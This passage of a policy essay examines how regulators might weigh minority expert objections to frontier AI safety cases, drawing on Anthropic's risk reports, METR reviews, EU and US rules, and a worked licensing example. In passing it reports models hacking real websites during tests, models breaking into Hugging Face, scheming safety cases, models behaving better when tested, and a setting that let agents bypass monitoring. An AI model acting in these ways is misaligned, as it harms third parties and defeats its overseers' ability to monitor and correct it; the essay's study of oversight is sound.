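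Reviewers of a risk report can also miss a danger that the developer left out, like the allergy missing from the insulin pump's hazard log. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. About 50,000 people had access. The company later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it changed its rating of the risk in February 2026 from very low to low. The February report had not considered these platforms, and METR had not reviewed the chapters on biological weapons.

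These reviews went ahead because a developer agreed to them. Anthropic is not the only developer to agree, since Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Critics without an invitation have to rely on the published text. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz went through the August report claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He objected that Anthropic had listed eight ways in which a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, and that ruling out all eight would not rule out others. He also objected to the claim that monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. During one set of tests, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company did not notice until it searched its records later. Mowshowitz nonetheless agreed with the overall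 rating of "low", though he found many of the claims hard for an outsider to evaluate. Anthropic has no duty to answer such criticism.

### The European Union's Scientific Panel

The European Union has given independent experts an official way to warn regulators. On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. Members serve for two years and cannot work for an AI developer during that time.

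The scientific panel's strongest power is to issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and request measures from the developer, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how much support each step needs.

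| Step | Members needed, out of 60 | Who then decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing with outside experts and other interested parties | 3 | The panel's chair |
| Request for information from a developer | 20 | The AI Office |
| Qualified alert | 31 | The AI Office |

Any panel member can start drafting an alert, but a minority cannot issue one, however good its evidence. Three members can request a hearing, though the chair can refuse. If a hearing is held, the Commission has to publish who took part and what they concluded, which makes this the best option for a small group. An expert outside the panel has no right to put an objection to it and would first have to convince some of its members.

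The rules on evidence make it even harder to issue an alert. When the AI Office obtains information from a developer for the panel, only the member leading the task and the assigned contributors, normally two, may see it. If these three found something alarming, at least 28 colleagues would have to vote for an alert without seeing the material. The restriction protects trade secrets, but it also gives the other members a defensible reason not to vote for an alert.

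Once the panel issues an alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can ask for more information before treating it as complete. If the AI Office refuses a panel request for information, it must tell the panel why. The regulation doesn't require the AI Office to give reasons when it closes an alert without acting, even though an alert needs 11 more supporters than a request for information.

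No article in the regulation deals with Scientific Panel members who disagree with the majority. The European Medicines Agency names the dissenters on its medicines committee and publishes their reasons. The panel could give its members a similar right in its rules of procedure, which it adopts by simple majority, but its secretariat has to agree to those rules. The AI Office, which receives the panel's warnings, runs the secretariat jointly with the Commission's research centre, so it has a say in how the panel records disagreements. The Commission can also dismiss members who disclose confidential information when explaining a dissent in public.

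The panel appears not to have issued an alert yet. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026, whose subjects included incidents in which developers lost control of models. The European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions that meeting but no alert. The panel could have issued one without an announcement, because the regulation does not list alerts among the documents that the secretariat must publish.

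### What US state laws offer an objector

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, but none creates a licence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. An outside expert can read the framework and criticise it. Members of the public can also report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but they cannot make any agency examine a developer's claim that its model is safe.

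SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously, and must send them monthly updates on what the company has done in response.

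This protection clearly covers an employee who has evidence that a model is dangerous. It may not cover one who believes only that a test does not support the company's conclusion, as METR thought of the staff survey, because a weak argument for safety does not necessarily mean the model is dangerous. That employee might still qualify if the company had made a materially misleading public statement about the risk, which the law forbids. Even then, the law protects the employee from punishment without requiring anyone to decide who is right about the science.

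New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by The Paypers, reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost them up to $1 million. Outsiders will have more documents to examine. The state's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

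The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could investigate an outside expert's objection using access the expert lacks. But if auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, they will not address an objection that the framework relies on a bad test.

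### How far do AI safety experts agree?

The available figures suggest that AI safety experts often disagree on questions of judgement. If they nearly always agreed, lone objections would be rare enough for a licensing body to examine each one at length.

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models can judge safety research. The models chose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model matched the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers estimated that a human would match them 77 per cent of the time.

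At that rate, disagreement would be routine on a panel. If five experts each had an independent 77 per cent chance of matching the label, all five would match it only 27 per cent of the time (0.77 to the fifth power). On a panel of 60, about 14 members would disagree with the label on a typical question. In the EU, 14 members are enough to ask for a hearing but too few for an information request.

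These numbers are weak evidence about who would be right in a dispute over a safety case. The "correct" answers in *TASTE* are expert opinions, and some of the pairs may have been nearly equal in quality. Choosing the more promising of two research proposals also differs from deciding whether a safeguard works, which an experiment may be able to settle. With only 92 pairs, chance could move the 77 per cent by about nine points in either direction. The figure is a good reason not to treat a dissenter as incompetent, but a licensing body cannot use it to estimate how likely an objection is to be correct.

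METR's reviews of actual risk reports provide a second, smaller set of figures. In these reviews, METR questioned Anthropic's support for its safety claims more often than the claims themselves. Across the 2025 review and the updated review of the February 2026 report, METR gave verdicts on 21 of Anthropic's claims. It agreed with 18, mostly agreed with two and was uncertain about one, but for eight of the 21 it found at least one significant problem with the reasoning or the information provided.

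This pattern may not last. METR was willing to overlook weak arguments in 2025 and early 2026 partly because the models could not do much damage. As models become more capable, that reassurance disappears, and a flaw in the argument is more likely to affect the conclusion. The two sets of claims come from one reviewer and one developer, so they do not measure opinion across the field.

### Proposals for a licence

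Some developers now say that they should not be the only judges of their own models. Anthropic argues in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. Until governments set this up, independent auditors or standards bodies could do it by voluntary agreement. Anthropic does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if its competitors do not.

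On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). This would resemble a staged licence, with the burden of proof on the developer. Somebody would still have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate. Competitors are poorly placed to do that, because they have a commercial reason to find fault with a rival's case and a shared interest in keeping the standard low.

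The proposed limits have already met a technical objection. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan's reply of 4 December, argues that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Kaplan also warned that using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. If Kaplan is right, a developer could stay within a perplexity limit while its model became more dangerous.

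US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a ban instead of a licence. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI far beyond human ability, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Reason reported in November. It has not become law. Experts would still disagree under a ban, because the bill also covers less capable systems with certain "precursor" traits, and officials would have to decide whether a particular model has them.

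## What the cases share, and a procedure for frontier AI decisions

Whether governments license, limit or ban frontier AI, someone will have to decide what to do when a few experts say a safety case is wrong. Courts, regulators and companies have handled such objections in very different ways.

| Dispute | Objection | Admissibility test | Who tested it | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper canister, Sweden | Copper corrodes without oxygen and may crack | A doubt the developer left out that might change the result | Both sides and the regulator's contractors | Developer |
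| Brunsbüttel waste store, Germany | The licensing office underestimated attacks | A specific gap in the protection | Nobody fully; the court checked the office's work | Licensing office |
| Beef hormones, WTO | Residues in meat cause some cancers | Sound research on the actual product | The European Communities, in later studies | Government that bans the product |
| Skull Valley waste store, US | A jet might hit the casks | Six-part contention test | Licensing board, by hearing evidence | Developer |
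| Diablo Canyon reactors, US | New faults put the plant outside its licence | None for staff | Panel of colleagues, later the operator | In effect, the dissenter |
| Expert 5, US earthquake study | The ground may shake far harder | An invited seat on the panel | Nobody directly | No rule; the choice of average decided |
| Rosiglitazone | The drug causes heart attacks | None; the critics published it | Outside researchers, partly with company data | Company, from 2010 |
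| Eteplirsen | Nobody has shown that the drug works | A written appeal by staff | The company, in a trial of two similar drugs | Company, though an official relaxed it |
| Large Hadron Collider | A black hole could destroy the Earth | A coherent mechanism (Germany) or a concrete injury (US) | Physicists, by calculation | Objector |
| Anthropic's risk reports | The evidence is weaker than claimed | The developer's invitation | METR | No rule |

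The results varied as much as the procedures.

| Dispute | Outcome | Delay | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper canister | Court wanted more evidence; government approved | About 20 months, and part of the next two years | Against fast corrosion by pure water; cracking still open |
| Brunsbüttel | Court annulled the licence | Casks stayed, but the operator needed a new licence | Did not settle whether the store was dangerous |
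| Beef hormones | The ban's defenders lost in 1998 but kept the ban | The ban never ended | Unsettled |
| Skull Valley | Licence granted on a different argument | About three years | The store met the limit without the disputed assumption |
| Diablo Canyon | Managers rejected the dissent | None | Favours the agency on safety, but not on the licence terms |
| Expert 5 | Left out of some design figures | None recorded | Hazard estimates rose, but nobody confirmed the model |
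| Rosiglitazone | Restricted in 2010, mostly freed in 2013 | Three years of restricted sales | Heart failure risk real; heart attack risk smaller than first estimated |
| Eteplirsen | Approved | About two months | The trial of two similar drugs missed its main goal |
| Large Hadron Collider | Started as planned | None | Rules out fast destruction only |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Company corrected them | None | Company confirmed some of the errors |

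In most of these disputes, including those over the copper canister and Skull Valley, the objectors found a real weakness in the safety case but overestimated the danger or could not show how large it was. A licensing body that asked only whether the predicted disaster would happen would have dismissed the objections in both of those cases and missed the improvements that followed. Exceptions include the FDA reviewers, whose central claim about eteplirsen still stands, and Otto Rössler, whose calculation about black holes was invalid.

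Objections did best when an outsider could check them, such as the objection that a list left out an airliner or that a survey was miscounted. Experiments that one side paid for seldom settled a dispute, and the copper dispute is the clearest example. But Sarepta ran the trial that went against its own drugs. Random assignment and blinding left the company little room to influence the result, so a good design can partly make up for a sponsor's stake in the outcome.

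The objections rarely stopped anything for good. The longest-lasting prohibition, Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef, survived a ruling against it.

### Why famous disputes are a poor guide

These ten disputes cannot show how often objectors are right. A dispute becomes famous when it is long and bitter, which usually means the evidence was ambiguous, so half-right objections are probably much more common among famous cases than among objections in general.

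Larger collections have the same difficulty. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies on early warnings contained only warnings that authorities had wrongly ignored. For the second, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched for the opposite error, government regulation of something harmless. They found 88 claimed cases and judged only four of the claims correct: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Real risks therefore outnumbered false alarms by about seven to one among the cases that science had settled either way.

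That ratio depends heavily on the sorting rules. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if there was at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the activity was harmless. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that their criteria labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. On the other hand, most of the 88 came from writers who were looking for excessive regulation, so the list should have favoured false alarms. Seven to one is not a reliable estimate of the starting odds that a new objection is right. The swine flu case is also a warning, because the response to a danger that never came caused some deaths.

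A complete set of decisions is a better sample than a list of scandals. MacGregor and colleagues counted 155 disagreements in the five years of FDA approvals they studied. Of these, 12 per cent were between reviewers in the same discipline, and the rest were between disciplines or involved the agency's leaders. Ordinary dissent looks more like a statistician disagreeing with a physician than one expert opposing all the others, so a licensing body will miss problems if all its reviewers have the same training.

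### A procedure in six steps

The parts that worked can be combined into one procedure. It needs a licensing body that can hold back a release, and neither the European Union nor the United States has one for frontier AI yet. A developer's board could follow the same steps voluntarily, but it would be judging its own company.

Step 1 determines whether an objection is admissible. The objector must identify the claim in the safety case that they consider wrong or unsupported, describe a mechanism by which it could fail, and supply either evidence or a test that could show whether they or the developer is right. This step keeps the precision required by the American contention rule and the coherent account required by the German court. It drops the American requirement of a personal stake, and admissibility does not depend on how many colleagues agree with the objector.

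*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) contains an objection that would pass. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. Part of its argument was that causing such harm would take the stealth of the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else. The reviewers pointed to the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. They also cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes through a software error, although that is less than half of the $1 billion they had set as their threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, so they do not prove that a saboteur would succeed, but they show that DeepMind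 needed more than an analogy to support its claim about oversight.

This test turns away correct hunches, because a researcher may sense that something is wrong before being able to say how. Rejecting an objection for lacking data that only the developer has would also be unfair, so the licensing body should get that data itself before it rules. To decide what to examine first, it could borrow a scale from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which grades each problem as minor, significant or critical. A critical problem probably changes the main conclusion. The licensing body should do the grading, since objectors have an incentive to call their own points critical.

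In Step 2, the developer replies in writing. It can accept the objection and change something, or explain why the objection fails. Many disputes should end here. During the same review, METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about its model Claude Opus 4.6. One concerned training exercises that might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic supplied further results, and METR downgraded the problem from significant to minor. METR also learned that Anthropic's automated check had failed to run on 4 per cent of the exercises, though staff had checked those by hand. None of this was in Anthropic's own report. In a licensing procedure, the reply should be public unless it contains something hazardous, so that others can judge whether the objector gave up too easily. Replies take time from the engineers who know the system best, and lawyers will make them cautious. The procedure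 should allow only one reply and one response from the objector.

Step 3 is the bounding calculation, which may let the licensing body move on without settling the science. It requires the fewest resources of any step and is often the most useful. But the calculation may rely on something else the objection undermines, as the Swedish one did when it assumed that the copper was gone but the clay was intact. The objector should therefore see the assumptions and have a few days to challenge them.

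Step 4 is a test run by people both sides accept. Each side proposes names, and the licensing body chooses from those neither has rejected for a good reason. It pays the testers from a fee charged to all developers. Before the test starts, each side writes down which results would count against its position. The copper dispute went on for decades partly because this never happened. A joint test takes time and money, there may be few qualified people, and the result may be unclear. Either side might also stall by rejecting every name, so after a fixed number of days the licensing body should appoint the team itself.

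In step 5, the licensing body publishes a decision that answers the dissent. It states the objection in terms the objector would recognise, says whether it accepts the objection, and gives reasons. Panel members who disagree sign their own statements, as they do at the European Medicines Agency. If the question is still open, the burden of proof stays with the developer, who loses if the safety case cannot meet the risk criterion without the disputed claim. Written reasons take work and give both sides material for a lawsuit, but they also make it much harder to hide a warning like Björn Dverstorp's memorandum on the copper canister.

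In step 6, the licensing body attaches conditions to the permission and sets a date for reopening the question. The permission lapses on that date unless the developer submits an updated safety case, and new evidence can bring the date forward. It is difficult to decide which questions can wait. SKB's *Further documentation will provide clearer answers regarding the copper canister* points to the later licensing stages, but the Swedish court wanted the evidence first. Either position can be right, depending on the circumstances. A question can wait if the licensing body will still be able to refuse, with tolerable consequences, when the answer comes. If the next stage cannot be undone, the developer should answer first. Expiry dates make investment riskier, and each renewal adds to the licensing body's work.

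### The science court

The best-known alternative to such a procedure is the science court. Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, traces it to Arthur Kantrowitz, who in 1967 proposed an institution to judge disputed scientific facts before politicians acted on them. He wanted to separate the scientific part of a decision from the moral and political part, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the results. By 1975 the plan included cross-examination. The judges would come from fields close to the disputed one, so that they would understand the evidence without having already taken a side.

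President Ford's administration set up a task force chaired by Kantrowitz. Under its 1976 plan, the court would list the statements both sides accepted, rule on the contested ones where it could, and say where nobody knew enough to rule. According to *Proposed Science Court*, each finding would hold only until new evidence appeared. More than 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Virginia that September, and 28 leading scientific organisations backed a trial.

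In 1977 the governor of Minnesota suggested using a science court for a bitter dispute over a high-voltage power line. A mediator tried to get the power companies and their opponents to agree on a procedure but had failed by spring 1978, and the court never met. Jimmy Carter had endorsed the principle before becoming president, but his administration did not pursue it. Kantrowitz concluded that neither side in Washington wanted an institution it might not be able to control. Supporters blamed the failure in Minnesota on timing, because positions had already hardened. Critics took it as proof that the idea could not work, but a failure to agree on a procedure is weak evidence about how well the court would have judged.

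Some of the critics' arguments were good. The physicist Barry Casper pointed out that choosing which questions to put to the court is itself a political decision. Richard Talbott saw a contradiction in how judges were selected, since anyone who understands a technical dispute has probably formed a view on it. Others feared that a ruling would gain more authority than it deserved and that scientists on the losing side would lose funding. This last danger matters most for minority objections. For example, an official finding that copper does not corrode in pure water might have ended the experiments before anyone had measured how little it corrodes.

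The six steps keep Kantrowitz's separation of judge and advocate, and the idea that findings expire. Unlike in his proposal, the licensing body rules only on whether this safety case supports this decision, so scientists remain free to disagree. The steps also rely more on experiments than on cross-examination, because questioning a witness is a good way to discover that a figure for burning kerosene has no source, but it cannot show whether copper gives off hydrogen. Finally, the steps can begin without both sides' consent. The need for that consent was the obstacle in Minnesota.

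A science court would have the advantage that its findings could serve many decisions. If several AI developers test their models with the same method and outsiders think the method is flawed, one thorough hearing would be better than repeating the argument for every release.

### What changes for frontier AI

The most obvious difference is time. SKB's canister design has barely changed in decades, while AI developers replace their models within months. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues needed about four person-months, spread over three months, for a single round of review with very little back-and-forth. METR published its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in May. The reports also age quickly. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's August 2026 report covered events only up to 15 July, a gap that would have seemed harmless a year earlier.

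Reviewers who assess a model after release can also draw on its record in public use, as METR did for Claude Opus 4.6. A licensing body that decides before release won't have that record.

The best response is to let experts object to a method before the next model exists. Developers use similar tests and arguments for successive models, so a ruling on the method can carry over. AI also has an advantage because experiments on software are fast, whereas the copper in SKB's clay experiment stayed underground for 20 years. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026, attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The work revealed several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed one of them within a day.

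METR's work at Anthropic also shows how much objections depend on access to the developer's systems. Changing a single setting could relabel an agent's activity so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. METR thought some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so an outsider could hardly have described them in an objection. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check. It also notes that laws in California and New York already require confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risk from internal use. Objectors could work from redacted versions of these reports. Charnock and colleagues go further and want independent evaluators to work inside the company permanently, with the same access as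 its own risk staff.

Some evidence is too hazardous to publish, such as a full test result that shows exactly how a model helps an attacker, because others could follow it as instructions. The licensing body can still publish the disputed claim, the type of test and the overall score, and have a second team with access to the secret material confirm them. METR judges a developer's redactions by their scope, the stated reason, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affect any disagreement. For its report on four AI companies, METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. Publishing a redacted report is still far better than publishing nothing, although readers have to take METR's statement on trust, and Charnock and colleagues point out that the companies' redactions removed some context without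 marking where.

The lack of an agreed risk criterion is harder to work around. DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm", so Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues had to supply a definition before they could review it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses a target of one in 10,000 in its worked safety case and lists the lack of a derivation for that number among its unresolved challenges. Without an agreed limit, a licensing body has nothing to compare the result of a bounding calculation with. Until governments set one, it could hold each developer to the limits in that developer's published framework. Those limits may be too lax, but the developer cannot adjust them after seeing the objection.

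Frontier AI also lacks a settled theory connecting test scores to real-world harm. Engineers can estimate what pressure will burst a pipe, but nobody knows what score on a set of hacking tasks makes an attack on a power company likely. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, which was METR's main worry about the evidence on Opus 4.6. A reassuring test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a pump or a cask.

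AI can also write objections. A single person could file hundreds, each with a named claim and a plausible mechanism, and a developer could mass-produce replies just as easily. Because the effort of writing an objection no longer filters out people who are not serious, the admissibility test has to require something harder to fake, such as a result that others can reproduce, or a named expert who will answer questions within two days. The licensing body can merge duplicates and limit how many objections each person or organisation files, though a limit may shut out a correct objection that comes late in the queue. Using AI to sort the objections also has risks. When METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

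Finally, some releases are permanent. A regulator can withdraw a drug, but a developer cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, after publishing them. Conditions and reopening dates then have little effect. Harm can also occur before release. The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was still testing the models internally. A staged licence for frontier AI should therefore include a stage before the developer uses a model widely inside the company.

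### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer asks permission to release a new model. In its safety case, the developer claims that the model could not meaningfully help someone attack a power company. As evidence, it reports that the model solved 4 of 40 test tasks, or 10 per cent. Under the developer's published framework, any score below 20 per cent is acceptable.

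Three outside security researchers object that the developer allowed the model only one attempt at each task and gave it poor tools. When they gave an older model from the same company ten attempts and better tools, its score on similar tasks rose from 10 to 35 per cent.

| Day | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Objection | The researchers file it and propose a test: the same 40 tasks with ten attempts and better tools |
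| 2 | Admissibility | The licensing body admits it, because it names a claim, a mechanism and evidence |
| 7 | Developer's reply | The developer accepts that the score will rise, but predicts that it will stay below 20 per cent |
| 9 | Bounding calculation | If the score rises to 35 per cent, the model fails the developer's own limit, so the dispute matters |
| 10 | Test begins | Both sides accept a team and agree that below 20 per cent favours the developer and above 30 per cent the objectors |
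| 31 | Test ends | The team reports the score to both sides |
| 35 | Decision | The licensing body publishes its reasons, without the tasks |
| 125 | Reopening | The permission lapses unless the developer submits an updated safety case |

If the score is 14 per cent, the licensing body allows the release and explains why the objection failed. If it is 33 per cent, the developer has to add safeguards and show that they work. A score of 25 per cent confirms neither prediction, but it is above the limit in the safety case, and the developer bears the burden of proof, so it has more work to do.

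Steps 1 to 3 can take place while the licensing body reviews the rest of the safety case, so only the three-week test adds much delay. Whether the test is worth it depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the objection is right, s the chance that the test would then confirm it, V the loss avoided by holding the model back, and C the cost of waiting. If the licensing body would otherwise allow the release, it should wait for the test when

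p × s × V > C

The product p × s is the chance that the test changes the decision for the better. Suppose the objection has a 10 per cent chance of being right and the test would catch the problem four times in five. The product is then 8 per cent. Suppose also that, if the objection is right and the model is released unchanged, there is a one in 20 chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage, so the expected loss is $500 million. The test's expected benefit is 0.08 × $500 million, or $40 million. Waiting three weeks for it costs the developer and its customers $30 million, so the test is worth the delay. It would not be if the objection had less than a 7.5 per cent chance of being right.

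| What changes | Chance the test changes the decision | Loss avoided | Expected benefit | Cost of waiting | Wait for the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | $500m | $40m | $30m | Yes |
| Objection only 5% likely to be right | 4% | $500m | $20m | $30m | No |
| Test catches only half of such problems | 5% | $500m | $25m | $30m | No |
| Test takes six weeks | 8% | $500m | $40m | $60m | No |
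| Developer can spot misuse and withdraw the model quickly | 8% | $250m | $20m | $30m | No |
| Objection 5% likely, but vetted customers get the model during the test | 4% | $450m | $18m | $10m | Yes |
| Objection 5% likely, but the developer will publish the weights | 4% | $2,000m | $80m | $30m | Yes |

The limited release to vetted customers is attractive because it reduces the harm from waiting by more than it raises the risk. Testing earlier would be better still. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can test unfinished versions of a model while training continues, which would bring the delay close to zero. The loss that waiting prevents is also smaller if attackers can already get an equally capable model elsewhere.

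The formula leaves out false alarms. If the test wrongly confirms one mistaken objection in 20, and refusing a safe model costs $200 million, the expected benefit in the first row falls by $9 million (0.9 × 0.05 × $200 million) to $31 million, which barely covers the cost of waiting.

If licensing a dangerous model would cause a loss of $500 million and refusing a safe one would cause a loss of $200 million, the licensing body should refuse outright once the objection has more than about a 29 per cent chance of being right. Above that threshold, the developer needs the test to overturn the refusal. Suppose the chance is 60 per cent and the test misses one dangerous model in five. Leaving out false alarms, the test would correctly clear a safe model 40 per cent of the time, a gain of $80 million on average. But it would also miss a real problem 12 per cent of the time, an average loss of $60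 million. The net gain is only $20 million on average, so a test with this miss rate is barely good enough to overturn a refusal.

These sums also show why developers should not make the decision alone. The developer bears most of the cost of waiting, while other people would bear most of the damage from an attack. A developer that expected to pay for a tenth of the damage would skip the test in every row of the table.

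### Obstruction and capture

People who fear obstruction will say the calculation looks more exact than it is. Nobody can measure whether an objection has a 5 or a 10 per cent chance of being right, and in the example that difference decides the outcome. Officials take the blame for disasters and rarely for delays, so they will tend to choose the higher figure. A rival company could pay for objections timed to disrupt a launch. If a developer releases a model every three months, a three-week test takes up almost a quarter of the model's time as the company's newest product.

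The licensing body can reduce some of these problems. It can publish its estimates of p, s and V, so that others can later check whether it is always too pessimistic. It can require everyone to object within the same period, run the tests side by side, and make objectors disclose who pays them. Fixed deadlines also help, but they carry a risk. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, reports that after a 1992 law on drug reviews, the FDA's approvals bunched up just before its deadlines, and those drugs later had more safety problems. A licensing body that misses a deadline should therefore be allowed one short extension, with reasons, and a missed deadline should never lead to automatic approval. These measures do little to answer the basic complaint that p is a guess. But the licensing body has to guess either way, because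 approving a model at once also implies a view about how likely the objection is to be right.

Those who fear capture have the better evidence at present. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. METR and Redwood Research could not question the model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and their agreement let OpenAI redact almost anything that was not already public. If companies can choose when to invite reviewers, they may do so when they expect good results, and reviewers who need the next invitation have a reason to soften their criticism. A joint list of acceptable testers might make this worse, because a developer could reject every tester who has embarrassed it.

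Charnock and colleagues propose several safeguards, including that evaluators' pay should not depend on their findings, that evaluators should wait before taking a job with the developer, and that developers should not be able to redact findings merely because they are unfavourable. They cite American nuclear plants, where the NRC permanently stations at least two inspectors. Inspectors who stay for years can become too friendly with the people they inspect, so Charnock and colleagues want peers from outside to check their findings. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worried that the public criticism in their review might discourage developers from publishing safety cases at all. A legal duty to submit a safety case would remove that choice.

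The two fears call for different protections, and how much each protection matters depends on who has power. As long as no outsider can delay a frontier model, it is more urgent to give reviewers access and a right to publish that the developer cannot take away. If a law later allows objections to delay a release, the time limits and the admissibility test will matter just as much.
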